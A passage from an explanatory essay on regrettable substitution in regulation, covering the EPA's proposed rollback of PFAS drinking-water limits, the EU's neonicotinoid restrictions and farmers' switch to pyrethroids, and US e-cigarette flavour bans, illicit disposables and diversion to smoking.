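In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in American drinking water: 4 ng/L each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 ng/L each for GenX and two other PFAS. Waterworks had until April 2029 to comply, a deadline 17 years after researchers found GenX in the Cape Fear River. On 18 May 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the limits for GenX, the two other chemicals and certain mixtures. The proposal would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give waterworks up to two more years to meet them.

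The reason given in EPA's *Proposed PFAS Rescission Rule* is that the previous administration followed an unlawful procedure in setting the limits. That reason is unrelated to toxicity, and the agency says a new review could lead to stricter limits. A federal appeals court had declined in January to strike the limits down without a full hearing, because the EPA's procedural argument was not clear enough. The court heard the case on 18 September, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

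*EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that the withdrawal was still only a proposal on 21 November 2026, so the GenX limit remains law. If the EPA completes the withdrawal, waterworks will have to filter out chemicals that American manufacturers have largely stopped making, but no national limit will apply to GenX, which replaced PFOA. The EU, by contrast, is considering restricting nearly all PFAS at once.

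## Return to older products: the EU's neonicotinoid restrictions

The substitutes for BPA, PentaBDE and PFOA were mostly less studied than the chemicals they replaced. But after the EU restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides in 2013 to protect bees, many farmers went back to pyrethroids, an older group of insecticides whose dangers scientists already knew well. Farmers sprayed more and some lost crops, but the switch probably did not leave bees worse off.

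### How a seed coating can reach a bee

Neonicotinoids are synthetic relatives of nicotine. They attach to receptors on an insect's nerve cells and overstimulate them until the insect dies. According to *Field evidence of bird poisonings by imidacloprid-treated seeds*, they bind more strongly to insect receptors than to vertebrate ones, which suggests that they are less dangerous to birds and mammals.

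Neonicotinoids dissolve in water, so manufacturers can apply them as a seed coating. The seedling draws the chemical up through its roots and becomes poisonous to the beetles and aphids that feed on it, so the farmer may not have to spray in the first weeks. But small amounts reach the pollen and nectar when the crop flowers. Most of the coating never enters the plant and can stay in the soil for more than a year, and wild flowers at the edge of the field can absorb it. Seed drills can also release toxic dust, which poisoned about 11,500 honey bee colonies in south-west Germany in 2008.

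The effect of ordinary use is harder to establish. In 2017 the UK's Centre for Ecology & Hydrology published a field experiment at 33 sites, partly paid for by the manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta. Honey bees near oilseed rape grown from neonicotinoid-coated seed did worse than others in Hungary and the UK, but better in Germany.

Neonicotinoids themselves largely replaced organophosphates and carbamates, which are more acutely toxic to birds, according to *Neonicotinoid exposure in Tricolored Blackbirds (Agelaius tricolor)*. Bennett and colleagues count the US switch as a regrettable substitution. When the US government banned some uses of organophosphates, manufacturers expanded the use of neonicotinoids and pyrethroids, and evidence is emerging that these also threaten the developing brain. But their statement describes the evidence against organophosphates as much stronger, so it doesn't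 establish that the replacements were as bad.

On British oilseed rape, neonicotinoid seed coatings replaced lindane, an older and more persistent insecticide. Regulators withdrew lindane seed treatments in 1999 because of the risk to people handling them, and approved the first neonicotinoid for the crop the following year (Scott and Bilsborrow, 2015, *An interim impact assessment of the neonicotinoid seed treatment ban*).

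### The restrictions and their exceptions

From December 2013 the EU banned most uses of the neonicotinoids clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam on crops that attract bees, including maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers. A few months later it also banned fipronil, an unrelated insecticide, on maize and sunflowers. Farmers could still sow sugar beet and winter cereal seed coated with neonicotinoids. In 2018 the EU extended the neonicotinoid ban to all outdoor crops, allowing their use only in permanent greenhouses.

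EU law lets a country authorise a prohibited pesticide for up to 120 days if a pest threatens a crop and no other reasonable means can contain it. Romania used these emergency authorisations for maize and sunflower seed from 2014 to 2016, and the UK allowed coated seed on 5% of its oilseed rape area in 2015. After 2018 the authorisations were mainly for sugar beet, which aphids infect with yellowing viruses. The EU's food safety authority, EFSA, reviewed 17 emergency authorisations for beet in 11 countries and found them all justified.

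In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a Belgian case, that countries cannot use emergency authorisations for seed coated with products that EU law expressly bans for that purpose. Governments could still permit insecticides that the EU continued to approve.

### What farmers did instead

The best evidence on substitution comes from Kathage, Castañera and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of restrictions on neonicotinoid and fipronil insecticides on pest management*. Interviewers surveyed 800 farmers, 100 in each of eight regions, who had all used at least one of the restricted insecticides. The farmers described their practices in two seasons before the restrictions and one after. Most of the researchers worked for the European Commission, which had imposed the restrictions, but the results did not make the Commission look especially good.

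The table gives the average number of insecticides farmers applied to soil or leaves in a season. A product with two active ingredients counts as two.

| Crop and region | Seed most farmers sowed in 2014 | Treatments, 2012 | Treatments, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, Aquitaine (France) | Coated with thiacloprid (90%) | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Maize, Aragon (Spain) | Coated with thiacloprid (78%) | 0.03 | 0.24 |
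| Maize, Lombardy (Italy) | Uncoated (82%) | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Oilseed rape, Czech Republic | Uncoated (87%) | 3.60 | 4.36 |
| Oilseed rape, Eastern Germany | Uncoated (97%) | 2.32 | 3.11 |
| Oilseed rape, East of England | Uncoated (97%) | 0.74 | 3.42 |
| Sunflower, Andalusia (Spain) | Coated with a pyrethroid (75%) | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Sunflower, Northern Great Plain (Hungary) | Uncoated (88%) | 0.23 | 0.85 |

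Where another coating was on sale, most farmers bought it. One such coating was thiacloprid, a neonicotinoid that the restrictions did not cover. Where none was on sale, most farmers sowed uncoated seed and sprayed more, mainly with pyrethroids. The share of farmers using pyrethroids rose from 62% to 95% in the East of England, from 60% to 86% in Eastern Germany and from 7% to 39% in the Hungarian region. Farmers' practices in Lombardy changed little because Italy had already suspended neonicotinoid coatings in 2008.

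Some farmers also changed when they sowed oilseed rape. In the East of England, 61% sowed earlier so that plants would be bigger when the beetles arrived, while 47% of those in Eastern Germany sowed later to avoid a different pest. Only 1% of the English farmers and 5% of the German ones reduced the area they planted with the crop.

These comparisons have no control group, and in the Czech Republic and Aragon spraying was already rising before the restrictions. The table also exaggerates the increase in total insecticide use because it leaves out seed coatings. If each coating counts as one treatment, the total roughly doubled in the East of England, from about 1.7 to 3.4, but was flat in the Czech Republic, fell slightly in Eastern Germany, and also fell in the Hungarian region. A coating and a spray are not equally harmful, but for most of these farmers the change was closer to replacing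 one treatment with another than to adding treatments.

### Losses on English oilseed rape

English growers had particular trouble with the cabbage stem flea beetle, which eats seedlings and whose larvae burrow into the stems. Scott and Bilsborrow (2019), in *The impact of the EU neonicotinoid seed-dressing ban on oilseed rape production*, surveyed more than 200 farms over two seasons. Farmers sprayed against the beetle an average of 2.0 times in 2014/15 and 1.4 times in 2015/16. They lost 3% of the crop to it in the first season and 5% in the second.

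The 2015 emergency authorisation allowed a more direct test. In the counties it covered, crops grown from coated seed were sprayed 1.0 times on average, and those from uncoated seed 1.9 times. Coating the seed therefore saved about one spray, although the farmers who obtained coated seed may have differed from their neighbours in other ways.

In the first season the beetle destroyed about 15,800 hectares. Farmers resowed 9,200 and wrote off the other 6,600, about 1% of the area they had planted. Scott and Bilsborrow's interim report, from the university consortium Rural Business Research, estimated the total cost at £22 million, including £19 million for buying and applying insecticide. This is the cost of the beetle rather than of the ban. It doesn't deduct the roughly £6 million farmers saved by not buying coated seed, and they had also sprayed in autumn before the restrictions. But it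 leaves out the damage that larvae did to surviving plants.

Industry-funded estimates are much larger. Bayer and Syngenta, which sold the restricted products, commissioned a study that put the cost to the EU's oilseed rape farmers at $977 million between 2013 and 2017, according to *An overview of agricultural neonicotinoid regulation*. The review also gives a figure of €510 million a year, more than twice that rate. Neither figure is a good basis for judging the policy unless we know what yields the calculation assumed farmers would have had without the restrictions.

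The long-term decline of oilseed rape is a more serious consequence. *Challenges facing the management of pesticide resistance* reports that the area under the crop fell by almost half, and that the UK went from exporting the oil to importing it, partly from countries that still use neonicotinoids. Some of the harm to bees may therefore have moved abroad, as factories do in carbon leakage.

The ban was only one cause of the decline in the UK's oilseed rape area, which peaked at 756,000 hectares in 2012 and had already fallen to about 675,000 by the 2014 harvest, the last before the restrictions affected the crop. Growers surveyed by Scott and Bilsborrow ranked crop rotation and low prices ahead of the flea beetle as reasons for cutting back further in 2015.

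### Sulfoxaflor, flupyradifurone and the French dispute

The EU did not approve the newer insecticides sulfoxaflor and flupyradifurone until 2015, so farmers could not switch to them in 2014. Both act on the same nerve receptors as neonicotinoids, but their manufacturers classify them as separate chemical groups. They fit the usual pattern of regrettable substitution better than pyrethroids do because they work much like the restricted products and had a shorter record of use.

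In 2018 researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, reported that bumblebee colonies exposed to sulfoxaflor produced 54% fewer males and new queens than unexposed colonies. The EU confined sulfoxaflor to permanent greenhouses in 2022. Flupyradifurone is plausibly an improvement because it is much less lethal to honey bees than the three restricted neonicotinoids, but laboratory studies have found that it can impair their behaviour and that some fungicides make it more toxic.

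France went further than the EU and banned every neonicotinoid, and later both newer insecticides. French farmers complained that competitors elsewhere in the EU could still use flupyradifurone and the neonicotinoid acetamiprid. In 2025 the French parliament passed a law that would have allowed acetamiprid again. More than two million people had signed a petition against the law by the time the Constitutional Council struck down that provision.

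Parliament tried again in July 2026 with an emergency farming law that allowed exceptions for both chemicals. LCP's *Acétamipride* (2026) reports that the Council upheld the law on 14 August, with two reservations. It also reports that the Council accepted that both chemicals affect pollinators and birds and pose risks to human health. If the food and environmental safety agency, Anses, agrees, hazelnut growers may be allowed to use acetamiprid, and growers of apples, cherries and sugar beet may be allowed to use flupyradifurone. In October a parliamentary committee rejected a bill to restore the ban, according to LCP's *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission*.

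*Betteraves sucrières* (2026), by the campaign group Générations Futures, reports that a supervisory council backed flupyradifurone for beet on 24 November despite reservations from the national agricultural research institute. Anses expects to decide in mid-January 2027, according to Boursorama's *L'Anses rendra mi-janvier sa décision sur la réintroduction d'un insecticide* (2026).

The label "neonicotinoid" is too broad for comparing harm. For honey bees, the lethal oral dose of acetamiprid is thousands of times higher than that of imidacloprid. The main worry about acetamiprid is now human health. In 2024 EFSA found major uncertainties about its effects on the developing brain and proposed cutting the safe daily intake to a fifth of its previous level.

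RTL's *On laisse faire la nature* (2026) describes organic beet farmers in northern France who use neither product but have more work and lower yields.

### Did the exchange harm bees and birds?

Cypermethrin and lambda-cyhalothrin, the two pyrethroids that English farmers used most, are about as lethal to honey bees on contact as the neonicotinoids clothianidin and thiamethoxam. But the neonicotinoids are far more potent when swallowed. The lethal oral dose of clothianidin is about four billionths of a gram, and cypermethrin's is roughly ten times as much.

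The difference in exposure matters more. A crop grown from coated seed can deliver small doses to every bee that feeds on it throughout flowering. Pyrethroids don't travel through the plant into nectar, and they usually break down faster in soil. Farmers also apply the extra sprays against flea beetles mostly in autumn, when few bees visit the field and winter oilseed rape is months from flowering. The substitute therefore probably does less harm to bees per field, even if two or three sprays replace one coating. This would not hold if a farmer sprayed a flowering crop in the middle of the day.

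Other species may have fared worse after the switch to pyrethroid sprays. A spray hits everything in the field, including the spiders and ground beetles that eat pests, and pyrethroids that wash into streams are extremely toxic to fish and aquatic insects. Neonicotinoids also harm aquatic insects, and they reach water more readily because they dissolve easily. It is unclear which group of insecticides does more damage overall.

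Some farmers chose substitutes that raised other concerns. In Aragon, the share using chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate, rose from 2% to 19%, and in the Czech Republic from 52% to 74%, though both increases began before the restrictions. This was a partial return to the chemicals that neonicotinoids had replaced. The EU withdrew approval for chlorpyrifos in 2020, partly because of its possible effects on children's brains. It withdrew approval for thiacloprid the same year because of its toxicity to reproduction and the risk to groundwater. The EU therefore acted on two important substitutes about six years after the first restrictions, which is slow but much faster than for most flame retardants.

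Removing the coatings directly benefited birds, which eat spilled seed. *The environmental risks of neonicotinoid pesticides* describes an experiment in which researchers fed partridges wheat coated with imidacloprid. At the highest dose, every adult died within 21 days. At a fifth of that dose, few more died than in the untreated group, but the females laid smaller clutches. Birds could still find such seed after 2013, because coated winter cereals remained legal until the 2018 ban.

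Thomas Perrot and colleagues looked for a recovery in French bird populations by comparing counts of 57 species at more than 1,900 sites in 2013–2018 and 2019–2022. Before the ban, insect-eating birds were 12% scarcer at sites with neonicotinoid use than at sites without, according to Garden Organic's *Birds show recovery after neonics ban in France*. Their numbers rose by 2–3% after the ban, according to Rare Bird Alert's *Birds Begin to Recover After French Neonicotinoid Ban*. If that rise took place at the treated sites, it closed about a fifth of the gap.

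Farmers were already using the replacements during the second period, so if the ban caused the rise, the birds benefited from the switch as a whole, not just from the absence of neonicotinoids. But the increase is small enough that weather or other changes in farming could explain it, and earlier research gives reason for caution about inferring cause from an association. *Using long-term datasets to assess the impacts of dietary exposure to neonicotinoids* examined 22 farmland species in England and found that neonicotinoid use was associated with declines in four and increases in nine, though the increases are not good evidence that the chemicals helped those species.

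Slow recovery could also reflect old contamination. *Human-Caused High Direct Mortality in Birds* discusses research that found three banned neonicotinoids in French farm soil after 2018. The paper gives two possible explanations: the chemicals had persisted, or farmers were still using them illegally.

There is even less direct evidence about bees. *Challenges facing the management of pesticide resistance* notes that few data are available, or have been sought, on whether pollinators became healthier. This omission is remarkable because the EU imposed the restrictions to protect bees.

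### A known product that did the job badly

Pyrethroids had been the main insecticide group on British oilseed rape since 1995, according to *Arthropod Pest Control for UK Oilseed Rape*, and scientists knew they were toxic to bees and fish, so ignorance does not explain what went wrong with them. More safety testing before 2013 would have done little to help English farmers with flea beetles.

Pyrethroid sprays were a poor replacement for seed coatings. A coating protects the seedling from the start, whereas a spray works only if the farmer applies it at the right time and in suitable weather. Researchers also found pyrethroid-resistant flea beetles in Germany in 2008, five years before the restrictions, and in the UK in 2014. Heavier use of the same sprays favours resistant beetles, so each treatment may protect less of the crop and farmers may spray again. A less effective substitute therefore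 raises the harm per completed job in the net-harm calculation, even if each litre is no more toxic.

Giles Budge of Newcastle University told the Science Media Centre that the EU had banned the coatings "without time to formulate a clear plan" for alternatives. Regulators could have foreseen the trouble where resistance was spreading among pests. But in Sweden, where winters are harsher and fewer pests had become resistant, the ban had no major effect on the area or yield of oilseed rape.

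## Return to a deadlier product: e-cigarette rules, cigarettes and unauthorised imports

When American governments restrict e-cigarettes, some users may go back to cigarettes, which are certainly worse. The older insecticide that European farmers went back to after losing neonicotinoids, by contrast, was probably no worse for bees. An e-cigarette, or vape, heats a nicotine liquid into an aerosol without burning tobacco, so the user avoids most of the toxic chemicals in smoke. *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind*, Jeffrey Smith's paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites an official estimate that smoking and second-hand smoke kill more than 480,000 Americans a year.

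Vapers who lose their usual product can also buy an unauthorised disposable vape, probably made in China. Whether a restriction does more harm than good depends heavily on how many of them choose cigarettes instead.

### Different rules for cigarettes and vapes

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires a company to get the FDA's authorisation before it sells a new tobacco product (premarket review). "New" means that the product was not on the US market on 15 February 2007. Older products do not need authorisation, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*. A company can also launch a cigarette by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one.

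Vapes had barely reached the US by February 2007, so nearly all of them are new and have no older equivalent. Their makers must show that each product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs how likely the product is to help smokers stop against how likely it is to attract people who don't use tobacco. Cigarettes from before 2007 never had to pass this test, and it is hard to see how one could. In 2022 the FDA proposed banning menthol cigarettes, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. A shop can therefore sell an old brand of menthol cigarettes that the FDA has never reviewed, but it can't legally sell a menthol vape that the FDA hasn't authorised.

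Congress was unwilling to take existing cigarettes away from tens of millions of smokers, but it could stop companies from adding to the range. That restriction makes less sense for a product that could replace cigarettes than it did when a new tobacco product usually meant another cigarette. Clive Bates, a campaigner for less harmful nicotine products, complained at an industry event covered by Tobacco Reporter that thousands of combustible products remain on sale alongside a small number of authorised vapes.

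### Millions of applications and few authorisations

The FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016 and eventually gave companies until 9 September 2020 to apply. It received more than 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, compared with just over 1,000 in the previous two years, according to *Tobacco Products*, a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Almost 132,000 still had no completed review at the end of 2025. Reviews took an average of 507 days, although the law allows 180. Subsidiaries of the cigarette company Altria (2026) argue in a lawsuit that the agency has never met that deadline.

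By May 2026 the FDA had authorised 45 e-cigarette products, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS and Nicotine* (2026). In August the FDA authorised a new Juul device and two types of pod, bringing the total to at least 48.

The contrast between 25 million applications and 48 authorisations makes the FDA look stricter than it was. One e-liquid company accounted for about 17 million of the nearly 26 million products in the queue, according to CSP Daily News' *FDA Reviews 99% of Tobacco Applications*. Many applications also failed before any scientific review. The FDA can refuse to accept an application that is administratively incomplete, or refuse to file one that lacks necessary scientific information. It decides whether to grant or deny permission only after those two checks. The FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Certain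 New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) gives examples of what companies left out, such as full ingredient lists, the device's maximum temperature and the amounts of harmful chemicals in the aerosol.

The main legal dispute was over flavours. In 2021 the FDA denied more than a million applications for flavoured vapes, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). The agency wanted evidence that a fruit or dessert flavour helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured vape did, by enough to outweigh its appeal to teenagers. The Fifth Circuit overturned denials because it found that the agency had changed its criteria after companies applied, which the court called a "surprise switcheroo".

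On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and held that the Fifth Circuit was wrong to set the denials aside as arbitrary, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The Court also told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether the FDA's failure to look at the companies' marketing plans had made any difference. The ruling addressed whether the FDA had acted lawfully, so it is not evidence about whether restricting flavours improves health.

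The dispute continued on other grounds. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that the demand for comparative evidence was in effect a binding rule, which the FDA should have opened to public comment first. The court set aside the denials in that case.

By then the FDA had relaxed the requirement for one company. In May 2026 it authorised its first fruit-flavoured vapes, made by Glas. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely over three months, but that mango and blueberry did not work significantly better than tobacco flavour. The FDA reasoned that Glas did not have to show an added benefit for adults because users must unlock each device, which makes teenagers unlikely to use it.

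There is better evidence that menthol helps smokers switch than that fruit flavours do. When the FDA authorised the new Juul products, it found that more smokers switched completely with the menthol pod than with the tobacco one, according to CStore Decisions' *FDA Authorizes Three New Vape Products*. If fruit flavours do little to help smokers switch, banning them does smokers less harm. But a trial that gives people a vape can't measure whether the flavour would have persuaded them to try one.

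### Did flavour bans send people back to cigarettes?

Several cities and states went further than the FDA and banned the sale of flavoured vapes. San Francisco's 2018 ban also covered menthol cigarettes. Abigail Friedman, a health economist at Yale, compared the city's high-school students with those in other school districts in *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales of Flavored Tobacco Products in San Francisco, California* (2021).

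The difference-in-differences method takes the change in smoking where a ban took effect and subtracts the change over the same period in places without one. The remainder is the effect of the ban, if smoking would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups.

Friedman found that smoking among San Francisco students rose from 4.7% in 2017 to 6.2% in 2019, while it fell in the other districts. Students' smoking odds more than doubled in San Francisco relative to those districts.

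Critics then pointed out that the city's students had answered the "2019" survey in late 2018. The ban had formally taken effect that July, but San Francisco did not start enforcing it until January 2019. Some shops may have complied early, so the finding is still possible, but the survey came too soon to test the ban well. San Francisco was also the only city in the treated group, so anything else that happened to its teenagers that year could have produced the same result.

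Later studies cover many more places. In *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (2023), Friedman, Liber and colleagues matched state and local restrictions to retail sales data and estimated that shops sold 12 extra cigarettes (15 in an earlier draft) for every 0.7 millilitres of e-liquid that went unsold because of a restriction. One Juul pod contains 0.7 millilitres, and the company marketed it as roughly equivalent to a pack of 20 cigarettes. On that basis, about 60% of the lost vaping moved to smoking. The data leave out most vape shops and online sellers, so people may have bought some of the apparently unsold e-liquid elsewhere.

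Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024) used survey data instead of sales data in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, state restrictions on flavoured e-cigarette sales were associated with a fall of 3.6 percentage points in daily vaping and a rise of 2.2 points in daily smoking, relative to trends in other states. If everyone behind the rise in smoking would otherwise have vaped, the diversion share (the rise in smoking divided by the fall in vaping) was 61%.

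The two estimates share two authors, a method and many of the same policies, so they don't independently confirm each other. Only a handful of states had adopted restrictions, mostly in late 2019 or 2020, just before or during the pandemic. New York and New Jersey had unusually severe early outbreaks, and such differences between states can violate the assumption of parallel trends. Massachusetts also banned menthol cigarettes, which should have reduced smoking there and hidden part of any switch back to cigarettes.

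Other economists have found a similar pattern, mainly in young adults. *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* (Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2024) found that the restrictions reduced frequent vaping among teenagers, but it also found evidence of a switch to cigarettes, which was clearest at ages 18 to 20. *Comprehensive E-cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use among Youth and Adults* (Saffer, Ozdogan and colleagues, 2024) also found more smoking among young adults, but no effect on vaping or smoking among people aged 25 and over. It found weak signs of more smoking among teenagers, but this comparison is unreliable because trends in the states with bans already differed from those elsewhere before the bans began.

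In *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that states with restrictions had less vaping, but smoking among teenagers and young adults fell less than expected. This is a milder result than San Francisco's, because smoking can still fall overall even if a restriction slows the decline.

By contrast, Hawkins, Kruzik and colleagues (2022) found that local restrictions on flavoured tobacco products in Massachusetts, before the statewide ban, were associated with reductions in cigarette and e-cigarette use among adolescents. Many of these restrictions covered other flavoured tobacco as well as vapes, which may partly explain the result.

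National figures also rule out a mass return to smoking among teenagers. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of high-school students who vaped fell from 27.5% to 7.8%, and the share who smoked cigarettes fell from 5.8% to 1.7%. If 60% of the teenagers who gave up vaping had taken up cigarettes, about 12% of all students would have become new smokers. Smoking might have fallen even faster without restrictions on vapes, but the 2024 rate could not have been much lower.

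Some switching among young adults therefore seems likely. The estimate of about 60% is uncertain and shouldn't be applied to 15-year-olds, many of whom have never smoked, or to older smokers, for whom Saffer and colleagues found no effect.

### The move to disposables

Juul's cartridges were the most popular vapes among teenagers until late 2019, when the company withdrew mango, mint and other flavours. Those flavours had driven most of its sales, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*. In February 2020 the FDA began to prioritise enforcement against flavoured cartridges but left flavoured disposables a lower priority. The share of high-school vapers who used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Students answered the 2020 survey between January and March, so Juul's withdrawal of flavours probably explains more of that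 rise than the FDA's policy does.

The FDA has told the courts that its crackdown on cartridges led to a substantial offsetting rise in young people's use of disposables in the same flavours. By the 2025 survey, 66.3% of students who vaped mostly used disposables, and 12.0% used pods or cartridges. A limit on BPA in till receipts similarly left BPS on sale. However, the share of high-school students who vaped fell from 27.5% to 19.6% between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, so disposables replaced only part of the lost use.

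Nearly all flavoured disposables are illegal in the US because the FDA has not authorised them. Thousands of unauthorised products are on sale anyway, according to GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026). In *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*, Burr (2026) puts their share at 86% of all e-cigarettes in America. Altria, counting only illicit flavoured disposables, has estimated more than 60% of the market. Burr is a former senator for the biggest tobacco-growing state and wants the FDA to authorise more products, and Altria sells authorised vapes that compete with the illegal ones.

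Most of these devices come from factories in China, which has banned flavoured vapes at home since 2022 but lets manufacturers export them.

Researchers at the University of California, Davis tested seven disposable devices from three popular brands. *Elevated Toxic Element Emissions from Popular Disposable E-Cigarettes* (Salazar, Poulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them released more lead in a day's use than nearly 20 packs of cigarettes. The lead came from metal parts in contact with the liquid, and the heating coils released nickel. Premarket review might well catch this manufacturing fault, since the FDA asks companies what is in the aerosol.

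But seven devices can't represent thousands, and without authorised vapes for comparison, the results don't show how much worse the illegal ones are. They also don't show that disposables are as dangerous as cigarettes, because lead accounts for only a small part of the harm from smoking. Most of that harm comes from breathing in the products of burning tobacco.

In 2019 and early 2020 an outbreak of lung disease among American vapers put more than 2,800 people in hospital and killed 68. Investigators linked most cases to vitamin E acetate, an oil that informal sellers had used to dilute cannabis vapes. Several states responded by restricting flavoured nicotine vapes, even though these were not the main cause. If the restrictions sent some users to informal sellers, those users faced more of the kind of exposure that had caused the outbreak.

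### Enforcement

In 2025 federal officials announced their largest seizure of illegal vapes, 4.7 million units intercepted in Chicago and worth an estimated $86.5 million. Shops tracked by retail scanners sold about 22.7 million e-cigarette units a month in late 2022, so the seizure equalled about six days of their sales at that rate.

The FDA admits it lacks the resources to pursue every unauthorised product. In May 2026 it announced that it generally would not prioritise action against vapes whose applications had passed the first two checks and were still pending. Applications for flavours other than tobacco must also contain the data needed to judge the effect on public health. These vapes remain illegal, and the agency can still act against devices that look like toys or have unusually high nicotine levels.

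The policy was controversial inside and outside the agency. It surprised senior officials in the FDA's tobacco centre, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Paediatricians, health groups and parents have sued, arguing that the policy lets companies bypass legally required review and will harm young people, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. Their legal objection is serious, because a pending application is not an authorisation. But the policy has some merit as a way of limiting regrettable substitution, because it directs enforcement at the products the FDA knows least about and gives companies a reason to submit test results.

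Slow reviews hurt law-abiding companies most. Altria and R.J. Reynolds subsidiaries complain that the delays hold their products back for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. Cigarette companies have an obvious interest in this argument, but a firm that waits for permission does lose sales to firms that sell without it.

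### The case for flavour bans

The main argument for banning flavours is that fewer young people will start using nicotine. In denying NicQuid's applications, the FDA noted that tobacco use almost always begins in adolescence, and that flavours are one of the main reasons young people vape. As many as 2.55 million young people vaped in 2022. Cotti and colleagues estimated that flavour restrictions cut frequent and daily vaping among teenagers by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The benefit is substantial if most of those teenagers would not have smoked. Adult smokers could still buy tobacco-flavoured vapes.

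Supporters of restrictions also argue that vaping leads some teenagers to smoke. Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, but they may be the ones who would have smoked anyway. Any smoking that vaping does cause is part of the harm of vaping.

In Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre's results, restrictions meant 36 fewer daily vapers and 22 more daily smokers per 1,000 young adults. The table uses the net-harm formula to show the change in harm, measured in daily smokers, if fewer people had switched to smoking or if vaping is more dangerous than its defenders think.

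| People who smoke instead, out of 36 fewer vapers | If vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking | If vaping does 20% of the harm of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20.2 more | 14.8 more |
| 5 | 3.2 more | 2.2 fewer |
| 1 | 0.8 fewer | 6.2 fewer |

The 5% figure matches the popular claim, which Burr repeats, that vaping is at least 95% less harmful than smoking. That claim rests on expert judgment rather than decades of data on vapers, so the true figure could be higher than 5%. But at the estimated rate of switching, vaping would have to be 61% as harmful as smoking for the restrictions to break even, and very few researchers believe it is that harmful.

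The result is different for teenagers if few of them switch to cigarettes. Suppose one in ten teenage vapers becomes a smoker because of vaping, and vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking. Each teenager who never starts vaping then avoids, on average, about 15% of a smoker's harm, so a ban reduces total harm unless more than about 15% of those who would have vaped smoke instead. A flavour ban could therefore help 15-year-olds and harm 20-year-olds, and its overall effect would depend on how many of each it affected.

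The calculation should also include smokers who would have quit with a vape. Smith cites a 2026 Cochrane review that found strong evidence that nicotine vapes help more people quit smoking for at least six months than patches or gum do. Preventing one smoker from quitting cancels out the benefit of keeping several teenagers from vaping. It is unclear how often flavour bans prevent smokers from quitting, because there is only weak evidence that fruit flavours help them more than tobacco flavour does.

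### A known danger and an unlawful one

The third premise, that the substitute does at least as much harm, is better established for a switch from vapes to cigarettes than in any of the chemical cases, because cigarettes are already known to be worse. The first premise also holds, because flavour restrictions did reduce vaping. The second is uncertain. Among young adults, a large minority or even a majority may have switched to cigarettes, but there is no good evidence of switching on that scale among teenagers or older adults.

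Cigarettes are subject to taxes, age limits and smoking bans, but they remain on sale everywhere. Regulators could make them a less attractive substitute for e-cigarettes. In January 2025 the FDA proposed capping the nicotine in cigarettes at a level too low to sustain addiction for most people. If that worked, a vaper who lost a favourite flavour would have much less reason to smoke, though the cap could create an illegal market in full-strength cigarettes.

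Users clearly switched to disposables, but the third premise is unproven. A disposable may well be worse than an authorised vape, and the findings on lead are a good reason to test more of them. But for someone who would otherwise smoke, even an untested disposable is probably less harmful. The fourth premise holds in an unusual way. The substitute was already illegal, so regulators did not need years to discover it and write a rule, as with BPS, but they could not enforce the existing rule against thousands of small importers and shops.

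## Why closely studied products are at a disadvantage

Companies mostly replaced BPA, PentaBDE and PFOA with less-studied chemicals, partly because of the scrutiny penalty. This is the disadvantage a product suffers from having been studied when regulators or buyers treat its untested rivals as safe. A solvent that damages nerves deserves to lose sales, but the penalty is the extra sales it loses when people compare its measured harm with an assumed harm of zero. If two solvents are equally harmful and scientists have tested only one, a government may ban that one and leave the other on sale.

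### Where the research goes

Researchers tend to study chemicals that other researchers have already studied. *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* (Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues, 2011) counted the chemicals covered in 119,636 articles that 78 journals published between 2000 and 2009. Twenty substances, led by copper, lead and zinc, accounted for 12% of the articles' 760,056 links to chemicals. The ranking of those 20 hardly changed over the decade.

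The contrast is sharper between well-studied chemicals and those on which regulators wanted more data. Six well-studied substances, including benzene and PCBs, had 8,267 links, while thirteen widely produced chemicals that the EPA had listed in 2006 as high priorities for more data had 352. The well-studied group therefore had about 50 times as many links per chemical. Of the 352 links, 242 were for a single chemical, and five of the thirteen chemicals had none. The list had little effect, since the thirteen had about 36 links a year before it and 39 a year afterwards.

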